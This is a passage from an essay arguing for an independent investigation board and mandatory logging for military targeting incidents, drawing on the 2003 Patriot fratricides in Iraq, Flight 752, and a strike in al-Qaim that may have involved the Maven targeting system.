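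An independent board, modelled on those for air accidents, could have made the most difference in Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado on 23 March and the F/A-18 ten days later. Air-accident investigators can issue urgent safety warnings before they finish an inquiry. A board with access to Patriot's software and recorded data might have warned every battery within days that friendly jets could appear as missiles, and Lieutenant White, the F/A-18's pilot, might have lived. That is optimistic, because investigators would have been working during an invasion and the British inquiry took about a year.

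Such a board would need legal power to question contractors and see secret files. It would also need to be independent of whoever fired, unlike the Iranian investigators after Flight 752. As with air accidents, a separate body would have to handle discipline. A board could study only a few of the thousands of reported strikes in depth, but it could choose some that journalists had not covered.

Mandatory logging would have helped most in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in al-Qaim. With a complete record, Central Command could have determined whether Maven had nominated the target. The answer would still have been of little use to his family in an American court, because the Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims against the government that arise in a foreign country.
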